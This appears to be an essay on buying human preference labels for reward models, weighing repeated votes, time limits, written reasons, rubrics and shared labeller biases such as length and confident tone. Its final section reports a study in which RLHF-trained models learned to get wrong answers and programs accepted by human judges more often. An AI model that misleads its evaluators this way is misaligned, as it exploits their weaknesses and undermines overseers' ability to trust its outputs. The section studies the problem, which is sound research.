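The formula predicts nearly the same gain. Two labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time. If their errors were independent and each was right with probability p, then p² + (1 − p)² = 0.72, so p was about 83%. Labelers agreed with the researchers equally often, so under the same assumption the researchers were also right about 83% of the time. A majority of three such labelers would be right about 92% of the time and should match a researcher on about 78% of pairs (0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17).

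This model assumes that every pair has a right answer, that all pairs are equally hard, and that everyone is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes. None of these assumptions is quite true, but the five-point gain rules out some alternatives. The vote wouldn't have helped if the labelers had all made the same mistakes, or if they had disagreed only on pairs where everyone was guessing.

The 92% is still probably too high, because labelers and researchers may share some mistakes, such as overrating long summaries.

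### What the vote costs

Under the (1 − 2η)² rule, a label's value is proportional to (2p − 1)², where p is the probability that the label is correct. Taking a majority vote of three labels multiplies 2p − 1 by 1 + 2p(1 − p). When p is 83%, the accuracy of OpenAI's labelers, that factor is 1.28 and its square is about 1.6. Three labels on the same pair are therefore worth about 1.6 single labels, compared with 3 if each label goes to a new pair, so voting wastes nearly half the money spent on labelling.

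Some of the waste comes from discarding the minority vote. A developer can keep it by training on a 2–1 split as two thirds of a win for one output and one third for the other. Votes on the same pair are correlated because they all depend on the same right answer, so three votes kept as a proportion are worth 3 / (1 + 2(2p − 1)²) single labels. The table's figures are for a reward model learning a slight general preference, such as one for answers that cite a source.

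| Accuracy of one label | Accuracy of the majority of three | Worth of the majority label | Worth of the votes as a proportion | Worth of three fresh pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 65% | 2.2 labels | 2.8 labels | 3 labels |
| 70% | 78% | 2.0 | 2.3 | 3 |
| 80% | 90% | 1.7 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 83% | 92% | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3 |
| 90% | 97% | 1.4 | 1.3 | 3 |

Keeping the proportion of votes recovers most of the loss when labelers are weak. It recovers nothing when they are good, because a lone dissenter among good labelers is usually wrong. A developer who knows the labelers' accuracy, p, can do slightly better by weighting each split by how likely the majority is to be right. At 83% accuracy, this raises the value of three votes to 1.7 labels.

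Separate votes are more useful than a single majority label when people disagree because the outputs are close. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 2–1 split suggests a score difference of about 0.7. A majority label drops the dissenting vote and pushes the scores apart as hard as a unanimous vote would. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) cites theoretical work by Wei and colleagues that favours separate labels when disagreement is common. It also cites Cheng and colleagues, who warn that majority labels are safer when the model's assumptions about labelers are wrong.

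The developer can get the same majority with fewer labels by requesting a third only when the first two labelers disagree, since a third can't change the result when they agree. At the 2020 agreement rate, they disagree on 28% of pairs, so the average falls from 3 labels per pair to 2.28. The developer could also have the two labelers talk the pair over, though that takes more of their time. Even at 2.28 labels per pair, the vote uses more labels than the 1.6 it is worth.

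### When the items themselves cost money

All of this assumes that a fresh pair is free. Sheng and colleagues wrote when online marketplaces such as Mechanical Turk had just made labels very cheap, and they pointed out that preparing an item could cost more than labelling it. If preparation costs ρ times as much as one label, an item with three labels costs ρ + 3 and an item with one label costs ρ + 1. The vote pays when

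worth of the majority label > (ρ + 3) / (ρ + 1).

If labelers are right 83% of the time, labeling each pair three times is better than labeling it once only when preparing a pair costs at least 2.1 times as much as a label. That threshold falls to about 1.0 times if the developer buys a third label only when the first two disagree. If labelers are right 60% of the time, the threshold is 0.7 times, even when every pair gets three labels.

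Chatbot comparisons rarely reach these ratios, because new outputs cost so little. A long source text doesn't make voting more worthwhile either, since every additional labeler has to read it too.

Sheng and colleagues tested repeated labelling on 12 datasets with known answers, including data on mushrooms, emails and thyroid patients. They simulated labelers by flipping the correct label with a fixed probability, then trained decision trees, which classify an item by checking its features one at a time. In one test, preparing an item cost three times as much as a label and labelers were right 60% of the time. Five labels per item beat one label on 11 datasets and tied on the other. This result fits the rule, because at that accuracy a vote of five is worth 3.3 labels, while an item with five labels costs only twice as much as an item with one.

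Their results with free items are harder to reconcile with the rule. On the mushroom data, when labellers were right 60% of the time, adding labels to the same 100 items worked better than labelling new ones. When labellers were right 80% of the time and there were only 50 items to relabel, labelling new items worked better, because the labels on those 50 soon became almost perfect and 50 items were too few to learn from.

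*Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers* (Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues, 2010; journal version 2014) extended this work. It again showed that labelling items repeatedly could work better than labelling more items once, when the items themselves were free. On the mushroom data, when each label had a 60% chance of being correct, ten labels per item worked clearly better than one label on ten times as many items.

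I suspect the decision trees are the cause. The rule assumes that a model averages out errors across similar items, but a decision tree keeps dividing its data into smaller groups and can fit individual wrong labels. In work that followed Sheng's, Lin and colleagues also argued that the value of relabelling depends on the kind of model.

Both studies tried keeping the votes as weights instead of taking the majority. This usually improved the trained model at 60% accuracy and made no difference at 80%. The table above shows the same pattern.

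### Choosing which items to relabel

A developer that pays for extra labels needn't spread them evenly, but Sheng and colleagues advise against concentrating them on the items with the most disagreement. If labellers are right 60% of the time, an item with 600 votes one way and 400 the other has an almost certain answer, but this method would keep relabelling it because the votes are split. An item with three matching votes would get no more labels, although those votes are all wrong 23% of the time. The method therefore uses most of the labels on a few items and never revisits unanimous mistakes.

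Their better score estimates the chance that the majority is wrong from the number of votes on each side. It starts from the assumption that every possible share of votes is equally likely. A 3–0 vote then gets a score of 6%, a 2–1 vote gets 31%, and a 600–400 vote gets almost zero. They combined this score with the uncertainty of ten decision trees trained on the current labels, so that new labels went to items where both the votes and the trees' predictions were uncertain. When labellers were right 60% of the time, the resulting models averaged 79.5% accuracy across the 12 datasets, compared with 73.7% when the extra labels were spread evenly.

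Ipeirotis and colleagues found a similar gain on eight datasets. The average chance that a model scored a random positive example above a random negative one rose from 0.770 to 0.825. They also found that the trees' uncertainty was useful because a wrong label makes it harder for the trees to fit the items around it, so their uncertainty tends to be highest near mistakes. The method worked much less well when the team scored each item with trees that hadn't trained on it, or with trees trained on perfect labels.

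### Finding careless workers without overlap

One reason to buy several labels per item is to discover which workers are careless. If each item has only one label, a developer has no other label to compare it with. *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) compared workers' labels with the trained model's predictions instead.

Their method first trains a model on the raw labels. It then compares each worker's labels with the model's predictions, on the assumption that a careful worker will match them more often than someone clicking at random. The next round of training gives more weight to labels from workers who match the predictions more often. Two rounds were enough in their experiments, but each worker has to label many items, or the estimate of their accuracy will be too rough.

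Khetan and colleagues proved an upper limit on the trained model's error for questions with two possible answers. With a fixed number of labels, this limit is lowest at one label per item if workers are right at least 82.5% of the time. OpenAI's labellers, at an estimated 83%, would be just above this threshold. Because the threshold comes from comparing upper limits rather than actual errors, it doesn't show that labelling each item several times is better when workers are less accurate.

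In the experiments, single labels did best even with much worse workers. In one, 100 simulated workers labelled 50,000 images in ten classes. Each worker had a 20% chance of being perfect and otherwise picked a class at random, so the average label was right only 28% of the time. With the total number of labels fixed, the new method still worked best with one label per image. A standard method, which judges workers by comparing them with each other, improved as the number of labels per image rose from one to five. So repetition helped to find the good workers, but only if the developer had no other way to find them.

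The result also held for real labels. Crowd workers had marked which of 80 kinds of object appeared in photographs from the MS-COCO collection, with about nine workers per photograph. Khetan and colleagues limited themselves to 35,000 of these labels, tried from one to seven per photograph, and found that one was best.

*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes something similar for preference labels from chatbot users. Each user sees two answers, one from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. An attentive user should choose the stronger model's answer more often, while a careless one might choose each about half the time, so a user's past choices can be used to estimate how attentive that user is. This avoids the cost of having several people label the same pair, but a careful user who prefers the weaker model's style would look careless.

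### One budget of 12,000 annotations, spent three ways

*Clean or Annotate* is closer to current practice because it uses real human labels and language models. It compares labelling 12,000 examples once, labelling 4,000 examples three times, and a compromise between the two. For the compromise, the researchers labelled 10,000 examples once, trained a model on them, and bought two more labels for each of the 1,000 examples whose labels the model fitted worst. They then took a majority vote on each of those 1,000 examples and continued training.

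They simulated these plans by drawing labels from existing datasets. The table gives the average score across three models, or two for question answering.

| Task | 12,000 examples, one label each | 4,000 examples, three labels each | 10,000 examples, 1,000 relabelled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting offensive posts | 81.5 | 80.4 | 81.6 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.1 |
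| Judging the sentiment of reviews | 61.3 | 59.8 | 62.0 |
| Finding answers in news articles | 28.6 | 26.9 | 29.2 |

Labelling every pair three times gave worse results than labelling each pair once for every model on every task, 11 comparisons in all. The compromise's advantage over single labels is much less certain. Its gains of 0.1 to 0.7 points could easily be luck, because results varied between training runs by about 0.5 points on the first two tasks, 1.5 on sentiment and 4.5 on question answering.

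The choice of examples to relabel seems to matter. When the researchers relabelled 1,000 random examples instead, the model they tested did worse than with single labels on all four tasks. On the sentiment task, about 57% of the labels that the better method picked were wrong, so more than half of the extra money went to examples that needed relabelling.

None of these tasks is a preference comparison, and 12,000 labels is a small budget for a reward model. With a larger budget, each new example usually improves the model less, but adding a label to an old example is still better only if it improves the model more than a new example would.

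### Choosing the better model is easier than measuring it

Developers also need labels for testing. After training two reward models, a developer might compare them on a few thousand held-out pairs and keep the one that matches more of the labels. Researchers often take more care over test labels than over training labels. For example, the MultiPref dataset has four labels per pair, and *ResponseRank* (2025) trains on one of them, chosen at random, but tests against the majority.

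That is sensible if someone has already paid for the labels. For a developer buying new ones, Dorner and Hardt proved that one label per item is best for finding the better of two binary classifiers, which are models that sort items into two classes. A reward model acts as a binary classifier when it picks the better of two outputs. The proof covers large budgets, and they conjecture that the result also holds for small ones. They checked nearly five billion combinations of accuracy, margin and label quality by computer and found no exception.

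Random label errors lower the measured accuracy of both models. Suppose reward model A is right on 80% of pairs and reward model B on 75%, and that labels are right 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to the models' errors. A will match 68% of the labels (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) and B will match 65%. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 3, but A is still ahead, and labelling more pairs will make its lead clearer.

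A vote of three would widen the gap to about 4 points, an increase of 32%. But it would leave the developer with a third as many pairs, which raises the sampling error by about 73% (the square root of 3 is 1.73). Dorner and Hardt show that a vote of three can never widen the gap by more than 50%, so the wider gap never makes up for the larger sampling error.

A developer who wants to know A's actual accuracy will get too low a figure from either method. A's measured accuracy is 68% with single labels, however many pairs the test includes, and 74% with votes of three, while its true accuracy is 80%. If the developer knows that the labels are 80% accurate, it can correct the single-label result by calculating (0.68 − 0.5) / 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.8. This requires an estimate of the labels' accuracy, and one way to get it is to label a sample of pairs several times.

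Dorner and Hardt list two other exceptions, which are when unlabelled items are expensive and when labellers make more mistakes on the pairs that only the better reward model gets right. The second could easily happen if the worse model has learned the labellers' bad habits.

Suppose that out of 100 pairs, model A alone is right on 6 and model B alone is right on 5, and that labels are 60% accurate on A's 6 pairs but 90% accurate on B's 5. With one label per pair, B would look better, and testing on more pairs would only make the developer more confident in the wrong model. Repeated labelling can fix this in principle, because even 60% accuracy leads to the right majority with enough votes, but this example would need nearly 50 votes per pair. If most labelers get A's pairs wrong, adding votes won't help, and the developer needs better labels.

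### Where repetition earns its cost

Labelling each pair several times makes sense when the developer has run out of useful prompts. If a hospital project has labelled all its real questions once, at 83% accuracy, adding two more labels to every pair raises the value of the data by about 64%. At OpenAI's rate of 1.1 percentage points per doubling of the data, that would improve the reward model by about 0.8 points. Tripling the number of pairs would have added about 1.7 points, but the hospital has no more real questions to label.

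Labelling each pair several times also makes more sense when labelers are very weak, especially if the developer keeps the votes as proportions. At 60% accuracy, three votes on one pair are worth nearly as much as three fresh pairs, so repetition is the better choice even if preparing a new pair has only a modest cost. I would still try to replace or train such labelers before paying three of them to label each pair.

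Labelling a small share of pairs twice is worthwhile in almost any project, because it shows how accurate the labels are. If labellers agree on 72% of 400 pairs, the standard error of that rate is about 2.2 points. Assuming independent errors, their accuracy is about 83%, with a standard error of about 1.7 points. The second labels cost less than 1% of a 50,000-label budget. Dorner and Hardt recommend starting a project this way and using the disagreements to improve the instructions and the choice of labellers, before labelling the remaining pairs once. A few labels from the researchers also help catch errors that the labellers share.

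Finally, a developer may want to know how opinions divide, and one label per item gives little direct evidence of that. Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021), in *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation*, studied this with questions about whether one sentence follows from another. In one example, a woman is sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and labelers judged whether it follows that she is listening to music. Three of the five original labelers said it did. When other researchers later asked 100 people, 93 said she might or might not be.

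Zhang and colleagues compared two models trained on 150,000 labels each. The first model's examples were all labelled once, while the second had 145,000 examples labelled once and another 500 labelled ten times each. The second model's predictions were much closer to how the 100 people had divided, scoring 0.22 instead of 0.57 on a standard measure of the difference, where zero is a perfect match. It also matched the majority more often, 65% of the time instead of 58%.

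Part of that gain may be due to the source of the extra labels. The ten labels per example were sampled from the same 100-person survey that supplied the test answers, while the single labels came from older datasets. Measured against the original labels, accuracy rose by only one point. Still, a model can't learn from single labels that a question divides people unless similar questions happen to get different answers, and the experiment moved only 3% of the budget.

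*PrivacyAlign* (2026) uses repeated labels for another contested judgment, whether an AI assistant's response reveals something private. Two to six people judge the responses to each prompt, recording which one they prefer and what each response leaked or left out. In one version of the training method, an AI judge uses all of these comments to score new responses to the same prompt. A second annotator who notices a different leak therefore adds information that a majority vote would discard.

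## Does spending longer on a comparison make the label better?

Instead of paying more people to label each pair, a developer can pay one person to spend longer on it. Evidence for doing this tends to mix up three things: how long a labeler happened to take, how long the task allowed, and how long the labeler spent on an assigned activity such as writing a reason.

### How long the labeler took

Labelling software usually records the time spent on each choice, but a longer time doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate label, because labelers spend longer on hard pairs and also get more of them wrong. Suppose a labeler spends one minute on each easy pair and gets 90% right, and spends three minutes on each hard pair and gets 65% right. The slow labels are less accurate, even if the extra two minutes raised accuracy on the hard pairs from 55% to 65%.

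A labeler may also be fast because they are good at the job. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students each compared 60 pairs of short stories written by AI models. Their median time per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. The researchers kept the fastest student's labels because that student was an English major and professional reader who kept a steady pace throughout.

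They also recalculated the results with each reader left out in turn. Dropping the fast reader moved the results by 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points, while dropping one of the others moved them by up to 4.1. The results therefore don't depend on the fast reader, but that reader may still not have been paying attention. Overall, 55.2% of choices favoured the models trained to reason before answering. If the fast reader had been clicking at random, the other six would have averaged about 56.1%, so leaving the fast reader out would have moved the result by only 0.9 points.

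Accuracy could not be checked, because the study had no reference judgments and two readers agreed on the better story only 52% of the time. The study's better evidence is that six of the seven readers were consistent with themselves. Their overall choices followed their own verdicts on at least one specific quality, such as empathy, far more closely than random clicks would have. A developer who has reference judgments for some pairs can more simply test fast labelers on those pairs before deciding whether to drop anyone.

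### Deadlines

Giving labellers less time sometimes produces better labels. Maddalena, Basaldella and De Nart (2016), in *Crowdsourcing relevance assessments*, had crowd workers judge whether documents were relevant to a search topic, with and without time limits. The limits improved agreement with expert judgments, and allowing 25 to 30 seconds per document gave the best results. Maddalena (2017), in *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, describes four experiments in which time limits unexpectedly helped.

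If a time limit makes labels both cheaper and better, there is no trade-off between cost and quality. The limit most likely helps by keeping people's attention on the task, but a limit that works for one task may be far too short for another. Labelers in OpenAI's book project needed about 2.5 minutes just to read a short section, so a 30-second limit would have left them guessing. Hurried labelers may also be easier to mislead with a confident wrong answer.

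In *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing* (2016), Krishna, Hata and colleagues went much further and made workers go so fast that they were bound to make mistakes. Workers watched a stream of images, each on screen for a tenth of a second, and pressed a key when they saw, say, a dog. They reacted about 0.4 seconds late, by which time several more images had gone past. Each worker saw the images in a different random order, so a program could combine their late keypresses and work out which images they had meant.

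The team compared five fast workers per item with three who worked at their own pace. The team also tried the method on text, with only two fast workers per item for the news articles.

| Task | Seconds per item, own pace | Seconds per item, fast | Share of targets found, own pace | Share of targets found, fast | Reduction in total worker time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding images of a given thing | 1.7 | 0.1 | 96% | 81% | 10 times |
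| Finding positive tweets | 4.25 | 0.25 | 97% | 84% | 10 times |
| Finding synonyms | 6.2 | 0.6 | 94% | 86% | 6 times |
| Finding articles on a topic | 14.3 | 2 | 94% | 81% | 11 times |

The fast workers missed more targets, but their picks were right about as often as the slow workers' picks. For images, ten fast workers found as many targets as three slow ones in about a fifth of the total time. This result was partly due to an image classifier, which the program used to estimate in advance which images were likely to qualify.

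This is the strongest case for quick labels in this literature, and it works because most of the errors are random, such as late keypresses, which average out when the image streams are shuffled. But 72% of the missed images were unusual examples of their category, such as a breakfast of eggs when workers were looking for cereal, and many workers are likely to miss the same ones.

The method also did badly when workers had to notice that something was missing. Asked to react to images without a dog, they caught only 31% of them. Slowing the stream to half a second per image raised this to 90% but left only a twofold saving. Comparing AI outputs often involves noticing omissions, such as a warning that only one answer includes, so a tenfold saving is unlikely to carry over.

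### Giving a reason

*Why Is That Relevant?* (McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, 2016) tested asking labelers for evidence, an inexpensive addition to their task. Workers on Mechanical Turk judged how relevant a web page was to a search. In one version, they gave only a judgment. In the second, they also pasted in two or three sentences from the page to support it. In the third, one worker gave a judgment and an excerpt, and reviewers then confirmed or changed the judgment. For each version, the team collected five judgments per page on 700 pages and paid 5 cents for each judgment or review. It measured accuracy against expert judgments of whether the page was relevant.

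| What the developer buys for each page | Cost | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One plain judgment | 5 cents | 65% |
| One judgment with an excerpt | 5 cents | 80% |
| One judgment with an excerpt and one review | 10 cents | 85% |
| Five plain judgments | 25 cents | 86% |
| Five judgments with excerpts | 25 cents | 92% |
| One judgment with an excerpt and four reviews | 25 cents | 96% |

Adding excerpts clearly worked better than adding labels here. One judgment and one review did about as well as five plain judgments, at less than half the price. Three judgments with excerpts came close to 90%, higher than five plain ones.

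The jump from 65% to 80% probably overstates the gain. If five workers are each right 65% of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right only about 76% of the time, and shared errors would normally lower that. For the majority to reach 86%, each worker would have to be right about 72% of the time. The same calculation gives about 77% for workers who gave excerpts. By the exchange rate in the fourth section, one judgment with an excerpt is worth four plain ones using the published single-worker figures, or about one and a half using these estimates. In either case, judgments with excerpts are good value if they pay the same as plain ones.

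The excerpt added little time for experienced workers. Those who completed 20 or more tasks averaged 29 seconds with an excerpt and 27 without. They were 8% of the workers but supplied about half the judgments. These workers took longer to learn the version with excerpts than the one without, so in a short project the excerpts would add more time per judgment than those two seconds suggest.

Reviewers saw the first worker's excerpt. In the version without a review, the team didn't use the excerpts, but asking for them still raised accuracy. Workers may have read more closely because they had to find an excerpt, or careless workers may have avoided the more demanding task. A developer who recruits from an open marketplace benefits either way, but one with a fixed staff benefits only if asking for excerpts makes people read more closely.

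When five people judged the same item, discarding judgments whose excerpts didn't resemble anyone else's raised their accuracy from 92% to 96%. On a preference pair, this could discard a correct judgment, because a labeler who noticed what everyone else missed would probably quote a different sentence. Some reasons can't be quoted, and about 10% of the time workers had to report that no text on the page supported their judgment.

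### Arguing with someone who disagrees

Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016), in *MicroTalk*, had workers write out the reasons for their answers and then showed those reasons to people who had given the opposite answer. Workers read a sentence and decided whether it implied that someone had lived in a place. The rules were tricky. For instance, holding national office counted as living in the country, but being born in a city didn't count as living there.

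On ten hard sentences, 51 workers who only gave answers were right 59% of the time. Another 116 workers also wrote a reason for each answer, and 66% of their first answers were right. That rose to 71% after they read an argument for the other side and could change their answers.

*Cicero* (2018) replaced the written argument with a live chat between two workers who disagreed. It used 23 questions, most of them from the earlier study, and gave workers five short, named rules they could cite in an argument. The 38 workers who chatted improved by an average of 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points for a group of 12 who only read one opposing argument. Each chat took 225 seconds of worker time on average, much of it spent waiting for the other person, while reading an argument and reconsidering took 14 seconds.

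The next table compares these gains with their cost, using the exchange rate for random errors and the workers' pay for each step. The last row assumes that the workers who chatted would have started at 59%, like the plain workers in the earlier study, and that each answer led to one chat.

| Form of care | Accuracy | Worth in plain answers | Cost in plain answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing a reason (Drapeau and colleagues) | 59% to 66% | 3.2 | 2 |
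| Writing a reason, then reading the other side (Drapeau and colleagues) | 59% to 71% | 5.4 | 3 |
| Live chat (*Cicero*) | 59% to 76% | 8.2 | 12 |

Unlike the live chat, the written methods were worth more than they cost. But the result for writing a reason could easily change, because the accuracy of the plain answers was so close to chance. If the workers giving plain answers had been right 62% of the time, a written reason would have been worth only 1.8 plain answers, which is less than it cost.

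The table may also understate the benefit of arguing, which can correct errors that most workers share. Drapeau's team tested this by simulating what each method would achieve with the same money on 20 questions. Accuracy from plain answers levelled off after three or four workers and never passed 65%, however large the simulated budget, because the majority was wrong on many of the questions. The full method reached 84% at $1.20 per question. Arguing lets the few workers who have understood the rule explain it to the majority, who would otherwise outvote them.

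I wouldn't rely on the 84%, however. It depended on keeping only workers who used long words and sentences to explain their answers to test questions. Without that filter, arguing did only about as well as plain answers at 30 cents per question. The simulated budget left out the money spent on workers who failed the filter, and the same filter had little effect in pilots for *Cicero*. The correct answer to all 20 questions was also "yes", so I can't tell from the experiment whether workers reasoned well or just grew more willing to say yes.

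Live discussion did best on a word puzzle with seven to ten possible answers. Twelve workers went from 67% correct to 98.8%, or one wrong answer in 84. The researchers had checked that each puzzle had a single best answer, and once someone pointed it out, the others could see why it was right. Many preference pairs have no such answer. OpenAI's researchers usually agreed after a discussion, but people may agree only because one of them gave way. In an early version of Drapeau's system, almost as many workers gave up a right answer because of a bad argument as gave up a wrong answer because of a good one.

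### Marking what is wrong with a response

All of those experiments used simple questions rather than pairs of AI outputs. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of long AI answers to difficult questions about documents. Annotators marked the passages they liked and disliked in both answers, ticked reasons from a list, and then chose the better answer. This took 455 seconds per pair, compared with 419 seconds for only choosing the better answer.

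The extra 36 seconds are only 9% of the total because reading the question and two long answers takes so long. If a plain choice took one minute, the same 36 seconds would add 60%. Earlier evidence on how much time marking text adds is unclear because two teams report the same study differently. CH-Wang's team cites a 2007 study by Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko as finding that marking adds little work, while McDonnell's team cites it as finding that marking doubled the time.

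A language model then rewrote the answers, fixing one disliked passage at a time. Each fix gave a new training pair, with the fixed version preferred over the one before it. Annotators disliked an average of 4.7 passages per answer, so a session could produce an average of 10.4 pairs, including the original choice.

The team trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each kind of pair, and four people compared their responses to 40 new prompts. The model trained on step-by-step fixes scored 1634 on the Elo scale, which chess uses to rank players, and the model trained on plain choices scored 1465. That gap means people would prefer the first model's response about 73% of the time, though the margin of error runs from just over 50% to about 81%. Putting the extra 9% into plain choices instead would have produced only 9% more of them. At the rate OpenAI measured in 2020, that would add little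 more than a tenth of a percentage point to a reward model's accuracy.

The step-by-step model also trained on more pairs, 1,303 compared with 277 plain choices, but that explains little of its lead. It still scored 1620 when the researchers cut its pairs to 277. The lead seems to come mainly from the kind of pair. An answer and its corrected version differ mostly in the faults the annotator marked, whereas two independent answers differ in dozens of ways, and a plain choice between them doesn't show which differences mattered.

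This experiment doesn't show that marking passages made people's choices more accurate, because the team didn't measure that and didn't train on the annotators' choices in the winning version. Different annotators seldom marked the same passages. In the extra seconds, they recorded information that a plain choice leaves out, and the rewriting turned it into something a model could learn from. OpenAI's book project collected similar highlights in 2021 and trained a model on them directly, but this didn't improve its reward model.

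### Scoring against a checklist

A longer procedure can also make judgments worse. For *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers to judge answers to 30 legal tasks, such as drafting arguments or checking a contract. A language model had written versions of each answer to three standards: excellent, good and intermediate. For some tasks, the lawyers chose the better of two answers. For others, they scored each answer against a rubric, a checklist of points to award and deduct that legal experts had written for that task.

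| | Choosing between two answers | Scoring with a rubric |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judgments collected | 1,530 | 1,539 |
| Favoured the answer written to the higher standard | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |
| Cost at $125 an hour | $4 | $10 |

Three answers can be ranked with either three rubric scores or three pairwise choices, so the times for the two methods can be compared. The rubrics took more than twice as long and did little better than chance. About three quarters of the time, two answers written to different standards got the same mark on a given checklist item. Collecting more scores wouldn't fix that, because every lawyer who used the rubric missed the same differences.

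But length may explain much of the choices' success. The answer written to the higher standard was the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. Yang and colleagues replaced the weaker answer in 300 of the pairs with a new version that was longer than the excellent one, then had 12 of the lawyers judge those pairs again. The share who preferred the excellent answer fell from 70% to 44%. If being longer helped the excellent answer as much as being shorter hurt it, the lawyers would have picked it about 57% of the time at equal length. That is barely better than the rubric's 54%, which may also have benefited from length. Longer legal answers may be more thorough, so the lawyers weren't necessarily wrong to prefer them.

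Yang and colleagues also split their results by how long the lawyers took. Choices favoured the higher standard 64.9% of the time in the faster half and 70.8% in the slower half. If that gap is real, a slow choice is worth about two fast ones, so it is a better use of time only if it takes less than twice as long. When working times are split this way, the slower half usually takes more than twice as long as the faster half. The gap may also be due to chance, since the overall figure of 66.9% has a margin of error of nearly 5 points either way. And because the lawyers set their own pace, the split can't show what would happen if a developer told fast labellers to slow down.

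### The experiment that would settle it

None of this evidence supports simply giving labelers more time. The best-supported method is asking them for a short reason tied to the text, which raised accuracy at the same pay in McDonnell's experiment. Having a second person review the judgment and the reason is also well supported. Marking faults is worth trying when the outputs are long and a model can rewrite them, although its benefit comes from better training pairs. Having labelers argue costs more and makes the most sense for questions with a right answer that most people miss.

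None of these studies trained reward models on quick and slow labels of the same pairs at equal cost. Yang and colleagues deliberately left training to later work, and CH-Wang and colleagues compared different kinds of training pair. A developer could run this test with, say, 200 labeler hours for each method. The quick group would label 12,000 pairs at one minute each, and the slow group would label 3,000 of those pairs at four minutes each. The developer would train a reward model on each set of labels and test both models against reference judgments from people in neither group.

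The test set would have to be large if labelling errors are random, because the fourth section's estimates suggest that even a worthwhile form of care may then improve a reward model by less than one percentage point. If the two reward models disagreed on 15% of the test pairs, detecting a difference of 0.7 points at two standard errors would take about 12,000 reference judgments, as many as the labels the quick group produced. A much smaller test would be enough if the quick labellers shared a bad habit that the slow ones avoided, because the difference could then be far larger.

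## Which labelling errors remain however many labels are collected?

Adding labels averages out random mistakes but can't correct a mistake that most labellers make. In an invented example, a quarter of the pairs contain a misleading cue, such as a confident tone in the worse output. Quick labellers choose wrongly 70% of the time on those pairs and 15% of the time on the rest, so one quick label is right about 71% of the time (0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.85). Careful labellers ignore the cue but make random mistakes on 20% of all pairs, so one careful label is right 80% of the time.

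The two kinds of label differ by only nine points. The gap grows when the developer takes a majority vote:

| Labels per pair | Quick, pairs with the cue | Quick, other pairs | Quick, all pairs | Careful, all pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 85% | 71% | 80% |
| 3 | 22% | 94% | 76% | 90% |
| 7 | 13% | 99% | 77% | 97% |
| 25 | 2% | nearly 100% | 75% | nearly 100% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 100% | 75% | 100% |

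Quick votes are most accurate with seven labels per pair, but even then they are less accurate than one careful label. Beyond seven, extra votes mostly make the majority more likely to choose wrongly on pairs with the misleading cue, and accuracy falls back to 75%.

The exchange rate for random errors would mislead a developer here. If careful labels are 80% accurate and quick ones 71%, that rate makes one careful label worth about two quick ones, so a developer who could buy five quick labels for the price of a careful one would choose the quick labels. That might still work in a small project, because the reward model has plenty to learn from the pairs without the cue. In a large project, the reward model learns that the output with the cue wins 70% of the time, and further labels only make that estimate more precise.

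Agreement rates would also mislead the developer. Two quick labellers agree on 70% of all pairs and two careful ones on 68%, so a developer who judged labellers by agreement would wrongly keep the quick ones.

All this depends on the cue misleading labelers more than half the time.

### Length and confidence

Copied sentences probably worked as a cue of this kind in OpenAI's 2019 experiments. Length may be another. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers make small edits to improve summaries, then tested whether other people and the reward model preferred the improved versions. People chose the improved version 84% of the time overall and 76% of the time when the edit had shortened the summary. The larger reward model chose it 83% and 63% of the time, respectively.

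So the reward model had a stronger bias towards length than the people whose preferences it was trained to predict. This is probably because longer summaries usually cover more, and length is easier for a model to detect than coverage. The lawyers in the previous section were also less likely to choose the excellent answer when the weaker one was longer.

Labellers can miss factual errors when an answer sounds confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious and uncertain. Crowd workers marked the errors in 1,500 outputs, and a separate group rated the outputs' overall quality. The researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

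The workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and they missed more of them when the answer sounded confident. The workers also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, partly because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

Carelessness doesn't explain these errors well. Earlier in the study, the team included answers that belonged to a different question, and workers rated them lower than the genuine answers over 97% of the time. The workers were paying attention, but factual errors are harder to spot than irrelevant answers.

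Ratings of confidence and overall quality correlated at 0.68. This doesn't prove tone raised the quality ratings, since good answers may also sound more confident. The workers also rated outputs individually instead of choosing between them. Hosking and colleagues suggest that trained annotators with good incentives might be less susceptible to tone, but they didn't test this.

### Judges who can't check the answer

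A model can also learn to exploit people's weaknesses. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared people's judgments of two 7-billion-parameter models before and after RLHF. One model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program. Automatic rewards, not these judgments, supplied the training signal.

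| Task | Reward during training | Wrong outputs people accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | Reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments | 41% | 65% |
| Questions | Reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 47% | 70% |
| Programs | Passing the two easiest tests | 30% | 48% |

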